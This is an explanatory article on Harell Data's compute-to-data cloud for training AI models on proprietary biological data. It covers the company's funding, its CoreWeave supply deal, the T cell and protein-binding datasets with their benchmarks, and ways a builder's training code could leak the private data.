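# Harell Data and its cloud for training AI on proprietary biological data

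## What Harell Data is and what it announced

Harell Data is a startup in Bellevue, Washington, that sells computing time for training AI models on companies' private biological data. A company with such data (the data owner) places it on Harell's cloud, where another company or a research group (the model builder) pays to train a model on it. The data owner gets a share of that payment, and Harell's system is designed so that the model builder never receives the data. Harlan Robins, Harell's founder and president, earlier co-founded Adaptive Biotechnologies, a Seattle company that studies the immune system by sequencing immune cells.

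Harell debuted on 17 August 2026 with $15 million from Fuse, Cercano Management and other investors. Fuse is a Seattle-area venture capital firm that backs young companies. Cercano Management grew out of Vulcan Capital, which invested Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's fortune. The biotech publication Timmerman Report broke the news in *Harell Data Debuts With $15M To Change Incentives* (2026). Neither that article nor a later story in GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, names the other investors.

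Neither news story gives a valuation or the type of round. Of two online directories, VCBacked's *Harell Data* lists the round as "Seed", while Simplify's *Harell Data*, a job-board profile, lists it as "seed" in one place and "Early VC" in another. Neither directory gives a source, so the type of round is best treated as undisclosed.

The company had 11 people at launch, split between Bellevue and Palo Alto, California. GeekWire names three besides Robins: Rakesh Nair, the chief technology officer, Saray Covey, head of operations, and Analise Polsky, head of sales. None of the 11 came from Adaptive, where Robins stays on as a consultant. (The name joins "Harlan" to "Ellis", Robins's eight-year-old son, who suggested it.)

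Early access to the platform opened the same week with data from two companies. A-Alpha Bio, also of Seattle, contributed some of its measurements of how strongly proteins bind to each other, and Adaptive contributed some of its data on T cell receptors, the proteins with which immune cells recognise their targets. Timmerman Report uses the word "some" for both contributions, and the launch coverage doesn't give amounts. Robins helped found Adaptive, so its participation is weaker evidence that data owners in general want this service than an unconnected company's would be. A-Alpha Bio's participation is better evidence, but it is only one company.

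### The argument from the Protein Data Bank

Robins's case for the business begins with AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind trained the 2020 version on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that dates from 1971. The scientists who did that work "never got a nickel", as Timmerman Report put it, while AI developers who took public data for free are now making fortunes. Robins makes the same complaint about ChatGPT and Claude. Robins told the publication that everyone agrees data is important, but that training data "isn't getting appropriately valued".

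The Protein Data Bank, the argument goes, is an exception. In many areas of biology and medicine no such archive exists, and a good dataset takes millions of dollars and years of labour to produce. A company that has spent the money will not give the data away. It could sell copies, but a buyer could then keep the file for good and use it for purposes the seller never agreed to. So the owners "effectively sit on it", Robins told GeekWire. Harell offers to let them charge for the use of their data without handing over a copy.

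The Protein Data Bank is an awkward example for someone who wants to sell access, because governments paid for most of it. In the United States, the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy support the archive, and public grants covered much of the laboratory work. Scientific journals also require researchers to deposit a structure when they publish it. The depositors got nothing from DeepMind, but they had already received salaries and grants to make something that anyone could use for any purpose without approval. DeepMind did not have to bargain with thousands of laboratories or convince each of them that predicting protein shapes with AI was worth trying. If every laboratory had held out for a share, the training set might well have been smaller and patchier. That is a guess, but it is at least as natural a reading of AlphaFold as Robins's.

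Others see the same shortage but want a different remedy. Ambrose Carr is head of data science at Biohub, the research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. In *4 strategies for scaling biological data for AI-based discovery*, Carr points out that biology has no equivalent of the internet text used to train large language models, and concludes that the field needs specific, shared datasets.

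AlphaFold does support Robins's premise that a large, careful dataset can be extremely valuable to a model. The need for such datasets is also likely to continue. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that AI tools in biology will keep depending on methods that learn patterns from large datasets. The strong part of Robins's case, which does not depend on AlphaFold, is that public money will not pay for every dataset and nobody can oblige a company to publish measurements it has already made with its own funds. Without paid access, others may realistically have no access to those data.

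The claim that owners leave their data unused is too broad. Recursion, a drug-discovery company, reports in *Accelerating AI Drug Discovery with Open Source Datasets* that it has released less than 1% of its data. It keeps the rest closed to outsiders but trains its own models on it. Recursion also credits the data with getting potential medicines into human trials faster, though it has an interest in saying so. Companies can also earn money from private data without a platform like Harell's. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2026), a market has already formed in which biotech companies generate proprietary data, train models on it and license the models to other life sciences companies. Adaptive itself made large deals over its immune data well before Harell existed.

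So Robins's description best fits a company that has valuable measurements but either has no AI team or doesn't want to build a business around selling models. The open commercial question is how many such companies exist and how many would trust a young cloud company with their data.

GeekWire also lists a promise that a dataset grows more valuable as the models trained on it improve. This may be true, since developers have returned to the Protein Data Bank repeatedly as their methods improved, and each new generation of models has got more out of the same structures. But a developer who already has a good model may have no reason to pay for another round of training on the same data. Which happens more often will depend on the dataset, and the launch coverage offers no evidence either way.

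### What a model builder pays for

An AI model of this kind is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions or billions of them. Before training, both the parameters and the model's predictions are close to random. Training is the process of adjusting the parameters.

Take a model that should predict how tightly two proteins hold together. The training software feeds it a pair of proteins for which a laboratory has measured the strength as, say, 8 on some scale. The model's output is 5. The software squares the difference, (5 − 8)² = 9, does the same for a batch of other pairs, and takes the average. This average is the loss, a single number for how wrong the model currently is. The software then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would push the loss up or down, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that brings the loss down:

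new parameter = old parameter − (step size × slope of the loss for that parameter)

Training then moves to the next batch. A training run is one job of many thousands of such steps, and if it goes well, the model makes useful predictions for pairs that no laboratory has measured.

The software needs the laboratory's measurements at every step, because it can't calculate the error without a measured value such as the 8. The data and the program therefore have to be on the same machine. Laboratories usually send their data to the model builder, but Harell sends the program to the data, an arrangement called compute-to-data.

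Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already been trained. A model builder might take a general protein model trained on millions of public protein sequences and train it further on a few thousand private measurements. This needs less data and computing than training from scratch because the model's parameters already have useful values. Fine-tuning is probably the more natural use of a platform like Harell's, since a single company's dataset tends to cover one narrow kind of measurement and is poorly suited to training a general protein model from scratch.

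Inference is the use of the finished model. The model takes a new pair of proteins and outputs a prediction, and its parameters no longer change. A single prediction takes little computation, but a drug developer may want millions of them.

All this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built for video games that can do a huge number of multiplications at once. Cloud companies commonly rent them out by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour. DeepMind said in 2020 that training AlphaFold had taken the equivalent of roughly 100 to 200 GPUs over a few weeks. At 150 GPUs and three weeks, that is about 76,000 GPU-hours.

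A hypothetical job shows how Harell's platform should work. A biotech company has measured the binding of 50,000 pairs of proteins and uploads the results. A startup with a general protein model wants better predictions for this kind of protein, so it picks the dataset, sends its model and training code to the platform and starts a fine-tuning run. The run uses eight GPUs for 100 hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the startup owes Harell $2,400, and Harell passes part of that to the biotech company. The 50,000 measurements stay inside Harell's closed environment throughout. The startup gets a model trained on them, which it can use to make predictions about its own proteins.

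Public accounts leave parts of this process unclear. Robins has not disclosed the data owner's percentage. Timmerman Report says owners are "paid upfront" and also receive a cut of Harell's revenue from model builders, but have no later claim on any resulting medicine. GeekWire ties the payment more narrowly to training runs, so it is unclear whether an owner earns anything when the startup returns to run inference. Neither article explains whether the startup may download its finished model or has to run it on Harell's machines. Simplify's profile of Harell lists "inference pods" among the features, along with data lineage, a record of which data went into which model. Inference pods would fit a platform where some models stay on Harell's machines after training, but a job-board profile is weak evidence for a technical claim.

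### The large cloud companies and CoreWeave

Robins first took the idea to the large cloud providers. According to Timmerman Report, Robins offered to bring them hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue if they would share some of it with the organisations whose data attracted the customers. The talks did not lead to a deal. Robins says this is understandable because the cloud companies already sell all the computing they can get, so they are "supply limited, not limited on customers".

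The reasoning holds for a cloud company with idle GPUs. Such a company gains from almost any new customer, even one whose payment it must split with a third party, because an idle GPU earns nothing. But new demand is worth very little to a company whose GPUs are all busy, because to serve Robins's customers it would have to turn away others who pay the full price and ask for no split.

Market conditions in 2026 fit this. Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026) reports that in August the cloud company CoreWeave had no spare capacity, revenue that had more than doubled, and a $104 billion backlog of undelivered business. But CoreWeave is only one supplier, and a smaller one than Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The account of the talks comes from Robins alone, who does not name the companies involved. They may have had other reasons, such as doubt that the hundreds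 of millions would ever arrive.

CoreWeave agreed to supply Harell even though it was sold out, probably because Robins asked it for something other than the revenue split that the large providers had turned down. CoreWeave mainly rents out Nvidia GPUs for AI work, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that it gives data owners any of its own income. Their cut comes out of Harell's revenue. CoreWeave therefore appears to treat Harell as an ordinary customer, and Harell takes on the split itself.

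Harell could hardly have bought the machines itself. CoreWeave carries $46.7 billion of property and equipment on its books, most of it GPUs, which is about 3,000 times what Harell has raised. Renting still leaves Harell with a tight budget. Robins says that customers will pay less than they now pay Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and Harell has to cover CoreWeave's bill, the data owners' share and its own staff from that lower price. Older chips might help. Simplify's profile lists Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200, all some way behind the Vera Rubin systems that CoreWeave was selling by the summer of 2026, and Fortune reports that some investors fear older GPUs will lose their value quickly. Renting older chips cheaply would suit a small company that mostly fine-tunes modest models, but there is no public information on whether Harell gets such terms.

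CoreWeave was already Harell's supplier when Harell launched in August. On 23 September 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year agreement. CoreWeave's newsroom says the agreement gives Harell the cloud "to train and fine-tune proprietary biotech datasets" while Harell scales up its platform. The wording is loose, since companies train models on datasets rather than training the datasets themselves, but it matches what Harell said in August. The description doesn't give the agreement's value, its length in years, the amount of computing capacity or any customers. It is also unclear whether the September agreement added anything to the August arrangement or only extended it for a longer period.

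Five weeks earlier, CoreWeave had disclosed more about a deal with another client. *Hudson River Trading to Build Next-Gen Research Platform* (2026) put CoreWeave's agreement with that trading firm in the billions of dollars and named the hardware. Little can be inferred from the difference, since CoreWeave's newsroom summary of its multi-year deal with Anthropic, a far larger AI company than Harell, also omits the price. The missing terms matter more for judging Harell's own position. A long contract secures scarce GPUs, but if it also commits Harell to pay for a fixed amount of computing regardless of demand from model builders, Harell could spend the $15 million quickly.

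CoreWeave had posted nothing more about Harell in its newsroom by 27 November 2026. Neither its September entry nor the August news coverage names a model builder that has paid to train on the platform.

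## The first two datasets and how they are measured

Harell's platform opened with data from two laboratory methods. Adaptive uses MIRA, which identifies the T cells that respond to particular antigens, and A-Alpha Bio uses AlphaSeq, which measures how tightly proteins bind to each other. Timmerman Report calls both datasets "well-curated", but no one has yet publicly described what the portions on Harell cover or how the laboratories checked them. The two companies' publications on their methods, and on models trained on the results, are the best guide to what a model builder could get from the data.

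### What a T cell receptor recognises

Most cells in the body constantly cut up some of their own proteins and display the pieces on their surface. These pieces, called peptides, are short chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A larger protein called HLA holds each peptide in a groove where passing T cells can touch it. If a T cell's receptor binds to the peptide and HLA together, the T cell can become active and, depending on its type, kill the cell that displayed the peptide. T cells find virus-infected cells and some tumour cells this way.

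The receptor has two chains, alpha and beta, each with three loops that touch the peptide and the HLA. The body assembles the genes for these loops partly at random, so T cells carry an enormous variety of receptors. HLA also differs from person to person, and each HLA type holds a different range of peptides. Adaptive's published modelling focuses on one common type, HLA-A\*02:01.

Nobody can test every possible pair of receptor and peptide. *ImmSET* (Garcia Noceda, Noakes et al., 2026), an Adaptive paper about a prediction model of the same name, estimates that one person has about 100 million different receptors. There are about 10¹³ possible peptides of 8 to 10 amino acids, because each position can hold any of 20 amino acids. Even if cells display only 0.01% of those peptides, about a billion remain. That makes 10⁸ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁷ pairs for one person, and a laboratory that tested a million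 pairs a second would need about 3,000 years to test them all.

A model that predicted the untested pairs well would be very useful. For example, a company designing a cancer vaccine around the mutations in one patient's tumour works with peptides that no laboratory has measured.

### MIRA, step by step

Testing one antigen at a time uses up a blood sample quickly, because every test needs its own share of the cells and the T cells that recognise any given antigen are rare. Klinger, Pepin and colleagues (2015), in *Multiplex Identification of Antigen-Specific T Cell Receptors*, got around this at Adaptive by mixing the antigens into overlapping pools. They ran one experiment on 30 peptides and blood from five people:

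1. They made ten pools and put each peptide into five of them, choosing a different set of five for every peptide. This set is the peptide's address.
2. They divided each person's blood cells into ten equal portions and added one pool to each portion.
3. They sorted out the T cells that had become active, using CD137, a protein that appears on the surface of recently activated T cells.
4. They sequenced the receptor genes of the active and the inactive cells, and noted which receptors were much more common among the active ones.
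5. For each receptor, they compared the pools in which it had responded with the list of addresses.

Suppose a peptide is in pools 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10. A receptor found among the active cells from exactly those five pools must recognise that peptide, even though nobody has tested the pair separately.

The number of available addresses is the number of ways to choose five pools out of ten:

10! ÷ (5! × 5!) = (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 252

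With ten pools, five per peptide is the best choice, since four or six would give only 210 addresses. The number of addresses grows very fast with more pools, reaching 184,756 for 20 pools with ten per peptide. An experiment can therefore cover hundreds of peptides and still leave most addresses empty.

The empty addresses help check for errors, because if receptors turned up in pools by chance, most would match addresses that belong to no antigen. In an earlier run with 16 antigens and eight pools, Klinger and colleagues had 70 possible addresses, 54 of them empty. All 259 receptors they identified matched one of the 16 addresses that belonged to antigens. When they repeated the test on the same person, they found 76 receptors both times and assigned each to the same antigen both times. The receptors they found only once were mostly rare. These results are good evidence that MIRA seldom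 assigns a receptor to the wrong antigen but misses some receptors.

The method has changed since 2015, and Adaptive now usually grows the T cells in the laboratory before the test to get more of them. *ImmSET* describes a version that starts with T cells that have not yet met an antigen and exposes them to the peptides so that the responding cells multiply. MIRA reads only the beta chain, so Adaptive runs a second method, pairSEQ, on some of the same cells to find out which alpha chain belongs to which beta chain.

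### Where MIRA's errors come from

Some T cells become active without any peptide. *Magnitude and dynamics of the T-cell response to SARS-CoV-2 infection*, which used MIRA on blood from 61 people who had had COVID-19, reports an average of about 161,500 sorted cells per peptide pool and about 7,200 in a control with no peptide. The background was therefore only about 4% of the average signal. But the counts varied widely between samples, with a standard deviation over twice the average, so the background will have mattered far more in samples with a weak signal. Growing the cells first also adds bias, because some T cells multiply more readily than others.

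The addresses also bias the data against receptors that react to several of the tested peptides. A receptor that recognises two peptides in the same experiment responds in every pool that contains either one. That pattern has more than five pools and matches neither address. *ImmSET* reports a receptor as positive only when its pattern matches one address exactly, so this receptor gets no label. The rule gives clean labels, but anyone who designs a T cell therapy needs to know about these receptors, because a therapy that also reacts to a healthy protein can harm the patient.

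The exact matching also provides many tested negatives for every positive, because each receptor responded to only one of the peptides it was exposed to in the experiment. Public databases mostly record positives, so model builders who use them usually create negatives by shuffling receptors and peptides into new pairs, a few of which may actually react.

Timmerman Report describes Adaptive's contribution to Harell as data on receptor "binding". If the data come from the peptide version of MIRA, that word is imprecise, because that version measures whether a T cell becomes active. Garcia Noceda and colleagues note that binding strength alone does not predict activation, and that some weaker bonds hold up better than stronger ones when the cells pull on them. A model trained on these data would learn to predict the cell's response, which is usually what a drug developer wants to know.

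### What Adaptive holds and what is already public

Adaptive doesn't publish a total. In its results for 2025, it mentioned "scaled TCR-antigen data generation" and two data licences to Pfizer, but gave no count of receptors or antigens (Adaptive Biotechnologies, 2026).

The *ImmSET* paper gives enough figures to estimate the minimum size of Adaptive's database. Its largest training sets have 500 peptides with 180 responding receptors each, or 90,000 positive pairs, all for HLA-A\*02:01. The validation and test sets add 249 other peptides with 50 receptors each. Tests on nine further HLA types add 302 peptide-HLA combinations, also with 50 receptors each. The total is 1,051 combinations and about 117,500 positive pairs. Adaptive drew these from a larger database whose full size is unknown.

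A lot of comparable data is free. *A large-scale database of T-cell receptor beta sequences and binding associations* describes ImmuneCODE, a large collection of MIRA results for the coronavirus that Adaptive released during the pandemic. By the time of *Distorted TCR repertoires define multisystem inflammatory syndrome in children*, a study of a rare complication of COVID-19, the MIRA collection held over 135,000 receptors specific to the virus. That is more than the minimum estimate for the private data, but it covers one virus and only the beta chain. In October 2025, Noakes, May and colleagues also released a small test set with both chains, containing 1,000 receptors and 20 peptides, in *A Public Benchmark for TCR-pMHC Prediction*.

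Other laboratories have contributed to public databases for years. *TCR-EML* (2025) assembled 349,716 samples with both chains and 2,316 different peptides, more than twice as many peptides as the minimum estimate for Adaptive. But the samples contain only about 32,600 distinct versions of the beta chain's most variable loop, so the same receptors must appear repeatedly.

The quality of public data is uneven. *A functionally validated TCR-pMHC database for TCR specificity model development* rebuilt receptors from a large part of VDJdb, a leading public database, and tested them with one standard method. It confirmed only 50% of the entries it evaluated. Some of the others may be real reactions that the test missed, but labels this doubtful seriously handicap a model trained on them.

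Adaptive's private data probably stand out more for their balance and consistency than for their size. Every peptide in a training set has the same number of receptors, one company made all the measurements in the same way, and the negatives are real. A model builder can't get this combination by downloading all the free data.

### How well models predict T cell targets

Researchers usually score these models by AUROC, which is how often a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that reacts than to a randomly chosen pair that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

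A model with a decent AUROC can still be of little practical use. If a million candidate pairs contain ten that react, a model that wrongly accepts 10% of the rest produces about 100,000 false positives. Many benchmarks therefore use AUC₀.₁, which counts only the range where a model accepts at most 10% of the non-reacting pairs. The benchmarks below scale it so that guessing gives 0.5, as with AUROC.

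Scores depend above all on whether the peptide was in the training data. IMMREP, a contest in which researchers predict unpublished results, has shown this several times. In 2022 and 2023, several methods reached a median AUC₀.₁ of at least 0.7 on peptides with known receptors, but none did better than random guessing on new peptides. *Lessons learned from the IMMREP23 TCR-epitope prediction challenge* acknowledges that the organisers' method of constructing negative pairs gave hints about the answers, which several of the 53 teams in the 2023 contest noticed.

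The 2025 contest used only new peptides. Adaptive supplied the answers from its own laboratory, according to IEDB (2025), the public immune database whose staff helped run the contest. *IMMREP25* reports 126 submissions for the 1,000 receptors and 20 peptides that Adaptive later released. The best methods scored 0.60, which was significantly better than chance and an advance on 2023, but far from good enough to choose a treatment. The top methods all used structural modelling, as AlphaFold does.

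Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Benchmarking Shows Limited Generalization Power of TCR Antigenic Epitope Prediction Models*, tested eight existing models and took more care than most to remove test pairs that resembled the training data. In one case they removed 40% to 70% of the test sequences. Most models scored between 0.5 and 0.67 on peptides from common viruses or others they had already seen, but near chance on the body's own peptides and on unseen ones. Performance stayed stable when only the receptor was new.

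Liao and colleagues also ran a finer test, using 21 receptors and 172 versions of one coronavirus peptide that differ by single amino acids. A laboratory had measured how strongly each receptor bound to each version. None of the eight models did better than chance. The test resembles a problem in cancer medicine, where a patient's tumour peptide often differs from the healthy version by one amino acid.

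Even peptides seen in training are harder to predict than the early contests suggested. *Structure-Regularized Interpretable TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026) presents a new model that beats the previous best on these peptides in a large independent benchmark, but its AUROC is only 0.571. The benchmark's makers had evaluated 50 models, and *CaliPPer* (2026), a paper on measuring how reliable such models are, cites their finding that 46.4% performed at or below chance on unseen peptides.

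### More receptors or more peptides

Liao and colleagues conclude that adding more examples for familiar peptides would not be enough, and that the field needs more balanced data and better model designs. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because it compares finished models that differ in many ways besides their training data, and doesn't show how any one of them would change with more data.

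The *ImmSET* paper has the more direct experiment. Garcia Noceda and colleagues varied the training set across 54 combinations of peptide count (20 to 500) and receptors per peptide (20 to 180). They trained a model on three random selections for each combination and tested all 162 models on the same 134 new peptides.

The researchers first had to rule out a way for a model to score well without learning anything useful. Similar peptides often attract similar receptors, so a model can memorise which receptors tend to react and ignore the peptide. To show this, they trained a model on receptors alone. It still appeared to predict reactions to new peptides that differed from a training peptide by one amino acid. The effect disappeared at four differences, so all the main tests use peptides at least four changes away from any training peptide.

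With this rule in place, performance still rose with more data of either kind. The best-fitting formula was

AUROC ∝ P^0.078 × T^0.036

where P is the number of peptides and T the number of receptors per peptide. Doubling the peptides multiplies the AUROC by 2^0.078, or about 1.056, while doubling the receptors per peptide multiplies it by about 1.025. Suppose a laboratory can afford 3,600 positive pairs. By this formula, 180 peptides with 20 receptors each give an AUROC about 10% higher than 20 peptides with 180 receptors each.

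So variety of antigens matters more, at least for predicting responses to new peptides. But Garcia Noceda and colleagues note that finding more receptors for a fixed set of peptides is typically faster and cheaper than starting on new ones. A data owner who wants to enlarge a dataset at low cost would therefore tend to add receptors for the same peptides, which are less useful for those predictions.

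Robins (2026), in *Predicting T Cell Recognition*, took the results as a sign that the model "is not nearing an early ceiling". The curves keep rising slowly up to 500 peptides. A combination of several ImmSET models averaged an AUROC of 0.706 on the 134 new peptides. If the formula continued to hold, reaching 0.8 would take about 2,500 peptides, five times as many, and reaching 0.9 would take over 11,000. Collecting more receptors for the same 500 peptides would be much less efficient, since reaching 0.8 would take nearly 6,000 receptors per peptide. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formula eventually predicts an impossible AUROC above 1 and so can't hold indefinitely. If the curve flattens early, the real requirements will be higher.

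The AUROC also varied widely around the average, from 0.393 for one peptide, which is worse than guessing, to 0.959 for another. A model builder can't easily tell in advance where a new project's peptides will fall in that range.

It is less clear how far the results carry over to other HLA types. Trained only on HLA-A\*02:01, the combined model averaged between 0.567 and 0.675 on nine other types, and its scores rose as the HLA-A\*02:01 training data grew, which is some evidence of general learning. But on the ten IMMREP25 peptides for HLA-B\*40:01, the model did no better than chance, and pipelines based on AlphaFold did clearly better. ImmSET beat those pipelines only on the ten HLA-A\*02:01 peptides, where it had the advantage of training data from the same laboratory methods as the test data. It may therefore have learned some quirks of those methods along with the biology.

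The researchers also fine-tuned the smallest version of ESM2, a public model trained on general protein sequences, on the same private data. It scored consistently below ImmSET but improved with more data at almost the same rate, with exponents of 0.072 and 0.032. This suggests that the gain comes mostly from the data and doesn't depend on Adaptive's model design. Outside model builders could reasonably expect a similar gain if Harell gives them data of the same quality and variety.

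All of this comes from Adaptive's own staff, including Robins, and Adaptive has an interest in showing that its data are valuable. Outsiders can't rerun the experiment because the training data are private and the company is not releasing the code. However, the paper reports the model's failure on HLA-B\*40:01, and its main finding, that new peptides are the hard part, agrees with the independent benchmarks.

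Other ways of improving the data may also help. *Machine Learning Dataset and Benchmark for Accurate T Cell Receptor-pHLA Binding Prediction* describes models fine-tuned on a new public dataset, using a different method of choosing non-binding examples. The models beat existing tools by 17.4% on an outside laboratory test. Both the models and the data changed, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the data.

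### Binding affinity in numbers

A-Alpha Bio's data concern a simpler quantity, the strength with which two proteins hold together. Put proteins A and B in a liquid and some of them will pair up while other pairs fall apart, until the two processes balance. The dissociation constant describes this balance:

Kd = [A] × [B] ÷ [AB]

The brackets stand for the concentrations of free A, free B and the pairs. A lower Kd means a tighter bond. Kd equals the concentration of free B at which half of the A molecules are bound to a B. With 10 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre) of free B, half of the A molecules are bound if Kd is 10 nanomolar, and 91% are bound if Kd is 1 nanomolar.

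Chemists often convert Kd into an energy, the free energy of binding:

ΔG = RT ln Kd

R is the gas constant, 0.001987 kcal per mole per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvin, and Kd is in moles per litre. At room temperature (298 kelvin), RT is about 0.592 kcal/mol. A tenfold change in Kd changes ΔG by RT × ln 10 = 0.592 × 2.303, or about 1.36 kcal/mol. A Kd of 10 nanomolar corresponds to a ΔG of about −10.9 kcal/mol, and 1 nanomolar to about −12.3.

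Models usually predict log Kd instead of Kd because an error of one unit on the log scale always means a factor of ten in Kd, or 1.36 kcal/mol, whether the bond is weak or strong. In the earlier training example, the laboratory's value was 8 and the model's answer was 5. If the scale is −log₁₀ Kd, those values mean 10 nanomolar and 10,000 nanomolar, so the model was off by a factor of 1,000, or about 4.1 kcal/mol.

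### AlphaSeq, step by step

Classic methods of measuring Kd handle one pair of purified proteins at a time. AlphaSeq uses baker's yeast to measure a very large number of pairs in one tube. Yeast cells come in two mating types, and a cell of one type can fuse with a cell of the other. In a shaken liquid, the two cells must first stick together, which they normally do with matching proteins on their surfaces.

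A-Alpha Bio's yeast strains lack this natural glue. Instead, each cell displays a protein researchers want to study, such as an antibody fragment on one mating type and a possible target on the other. Two cells stick together and mate mainly if their displayed proteins bind. Cells whose proteins bind more tightly mate more often.

Every cell also carries a DNA barcode, a short sequence that identifies its displayed protein. When two cells fuse, the new cell has both barcodes, and an enzyme moves them next to each other on the same piece of DNA. The laboratory then sequences the joined barcodes and counts how often each combination appears. With a thousand proteins on each side, there are a million possible pairs, and the sequencer counts them all together.

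A protein that many cells display will take part in many matings even if it binds poorly, so the analysis has to correct the counts for how common each protein was at the start. The researchers also include some pairs with a known Kd. They use these pairs to work out how mating frequency relates to affinity, then convert the other counts into estimated Kd values.

Weak binders get the noisiest estimates because the yeast cells carrying them seldom mate. Random counting error alone would give a pair with 400 counts an error of about 5% and a pair with four counts an error of about 50%. Proteins can also behave differently on yeast than in a human body. Some fold badly or reach the surface in small numbers, and yeast attaches different sugars to proteins than human cells do. A weak AlphaSeq result may mean that the two proteins don't bind, or that one of them never formed properly. A company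 that finds a promising antibody this way still needs to make it as a free protein and measure it again.

AlphaSeq has a clear advantage for training a model over phage display, a common way to search for antibodies. Phage display starts with more than a million designs and returns a small number of the best binders, which is enough for someone who needs one good antibody. Training a model also requires data on which designs failed and by how much. AlphaSeq measures how strongly designs bind, including the middling and weak ones.

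### What A-Alpha Bio's data can teach a model

A-Alpha Bio is privately held, so no securities filing gives the size of its collection. The company trained its own affinity model, AlphaBind, on millions of measurements, so its collection contains at least that many. Its best-known public dataset covers about 105,000 antibody variants, all measured against a single short piece of the coronavirus's spike protein. The researchers made the variants by changing a few amino acids in a handful of starting antibodies. The dataset is excellent for learning how small changes affect one kind of bond, but it contains almost no information about other targets.

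AlphaBind is meant for a more practical use than the T cell models. It is for drug developers who already have an antibody that binds the right target and want a version that binds more tightly. A-Alpha Bio first trains the model on its general collection, then fine-tunes it on new measurements for that particular antibody and uses it to propose better variants. The company tried this on four antibodies and got substantially tighter binders for all four, with as many as 11 changes from the original. Each antibody needed only one round of new measurements.

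These results are encouraging, partly because the laboratory made and measured the new variants. But AlphaBind had data on each antibody and its target before it proposed any variants. A comparable test for a T cell model would let it train on data for the same peptide it is tested on, and older models also did reasonably well under those conditions.

The evidence on antibodies and new targets is thinner. *CaliPPer* finds a median AUROC of about 0.75 for antibody models and 0.55 for T cell models, but the antibody models had an easier task because they only had to predict binding to variants within a known family of antigens. The study's antibody data cover only 80 antigen variants from two families of pathogens, while its T cell data cover 783 peptides. *CaliPPer* concludes that current antibody data are not enough to build a model for antigens in general.

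AlphaSeq could help with that because it can vary both proteins in a binding pair at once. Whether the data on Harell varies both depends on what A-Alpha Bio chose to contribute. A million measurements could cover a thousand variants of one antibody against a thousand variants of one target, or they could cover hundreds of unrelated proteins. Only the broader dataset would give a model much chance with a new target. The narrower one would suit a company that wants to improve an antibody against the target it covers, though a few thousand new measurements might serve almost as well.

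Variety of targets probably matters for antibodies as it does for T cells, but this is an extrapolation from a different kind of data. Researchers could test it by repeating the *ImmSET* experiment with AlphaSeq measurements, training one copy of a model on many targets with few antibodies each and another on few targets with many antibodies each, then testing both on proteins unlike any in training.

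## Training a model on data its builder cannot see

Harell's central technical claim is that builders can train on its datasets "without the raw underlying data ever leaving the secure environment", as GeekWire put it. Neither that article nor Timmerman Report describes any controls behind the claim, so the rest of this section relies on comparable systems and documents published by Harell's suppliers.

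Other organisations already use compute-to-data. The US National Human Genome Research Institute built a cloud called AnVIL where researchers analyse genetic data in place, mainly because downloading so much data is slow and expensive, according to UC Santa Cruz's *New AnVIL Data Explorer makes valuable datasets more accessible for health research* (2025). Lifebit, a company that sells closed environments for health data, admits only approved researchers and releases only results that pass an automated check. A typical result might be a table or a chart, which a person can read before it is released. Harell's customers want a trained model, which consists of hundreds of millions of numbers that a person can't check by reading.

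### From login to finished model

The platform has to establish who the builder is before anything runs, because the builder may compete with the data owner or be in a country that the law excludes. Owners will also want to know whether they can turn away a particular customer. Harell has opened "early access" but hasn't published admission criteria or said who decides.

The safest design for letting a builder train on the data is a fixed menu of training programs, where the builder only chooses settings such as the step size. Harell's engineers could check each program once and reuse it. But a builder with a new kind of model needs to run its own code, and training requires giving that outside code access to the private data. Simplify lists "fine-tuning infrastructure" among Harell's features, which could mean either a fixed menu or a system that runs builders' own code.

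Even approved code should be able to reach only the dataset the builder has paid for, and only until the run ends. CoreWeave's object storage can give a job temporary credentials instead of a permanent key, and it can log access to the files. Harell hasn't said whether it uses these features or whether data owners can see the logs.

The simplest way to steal the data would be for the code to open a connection and send the file to the builder's own server. Harell has to block outgoing traffic to prevent this, which also stops the code from downloading software libraries during a run, so someone has to install them beforehand. CoreWeave puts each tenant in its own network segment, but the tenant here is Harell. The segment keeps CoreWeave's other customers away from Harell's machines but does not by itself restrict a program already running on them. Harell would have to write the rules that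 block outgoing traffic, and it has not described any.

Logs can also leak data, though more slowly. In the earlier hypothetical job, a biotech company uploaded measurements for 50,000 pairs of proteins. At roughly 500 bytes per pair, the file is about 25 megabytes. Suppose the 100-hour run takes one training step a second and logs the loss each time as a four-byte number, for a total of 360,000 numbers, or 1.44 megabytes. A program written to steal data could log fragments of the file in place of the loss and get out nearly 2,900 pairs, about 6% of the file. If the platform passes on only every hundredth value, rounded to three digits, the log can carry only about 4.5 kilobytes, enough for nine pairs. Error messages need similar limits, because a program that stops at a bad entry often prints the entry. Harell hasn't said what builders can see during a run.

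The finished model could leak much more data. One mid-sized version of ESM2, the public protein model that Adaptive fine-tuned, has 650 million parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 1.3 gigabytes, enough to hold the 25-megabyte file 52 times over. A dishonest program could write the dataset into the parameters. A limit on file size wouldn't catch this, and neither would a quick test of the model's predictions, which might barely change. It would help if Harell's own software ran the training loop and saved the result, with the builder supplying only the model's design. Keeping the model on the platform and letting the builder send it queries would be safer still, although even an honestly trained model can reveal something about its data. Harell hasn't said which of these it does, or whether it inspects models.

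Data lineage is the record of which data trained which model. A useful record would identify the exact version of the dataset, the code, the starting model and the finished model. Software can do this with a hash, a short string of characters that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Harell needs such a record to pay the right data owner. If Adaptive, for example, found that it had mislabelled an antigen pool, it would need the record to warn everyone who had trained a model on the data. The record becomes incomplete once a builder downloads a model and trains it further elsewhere.

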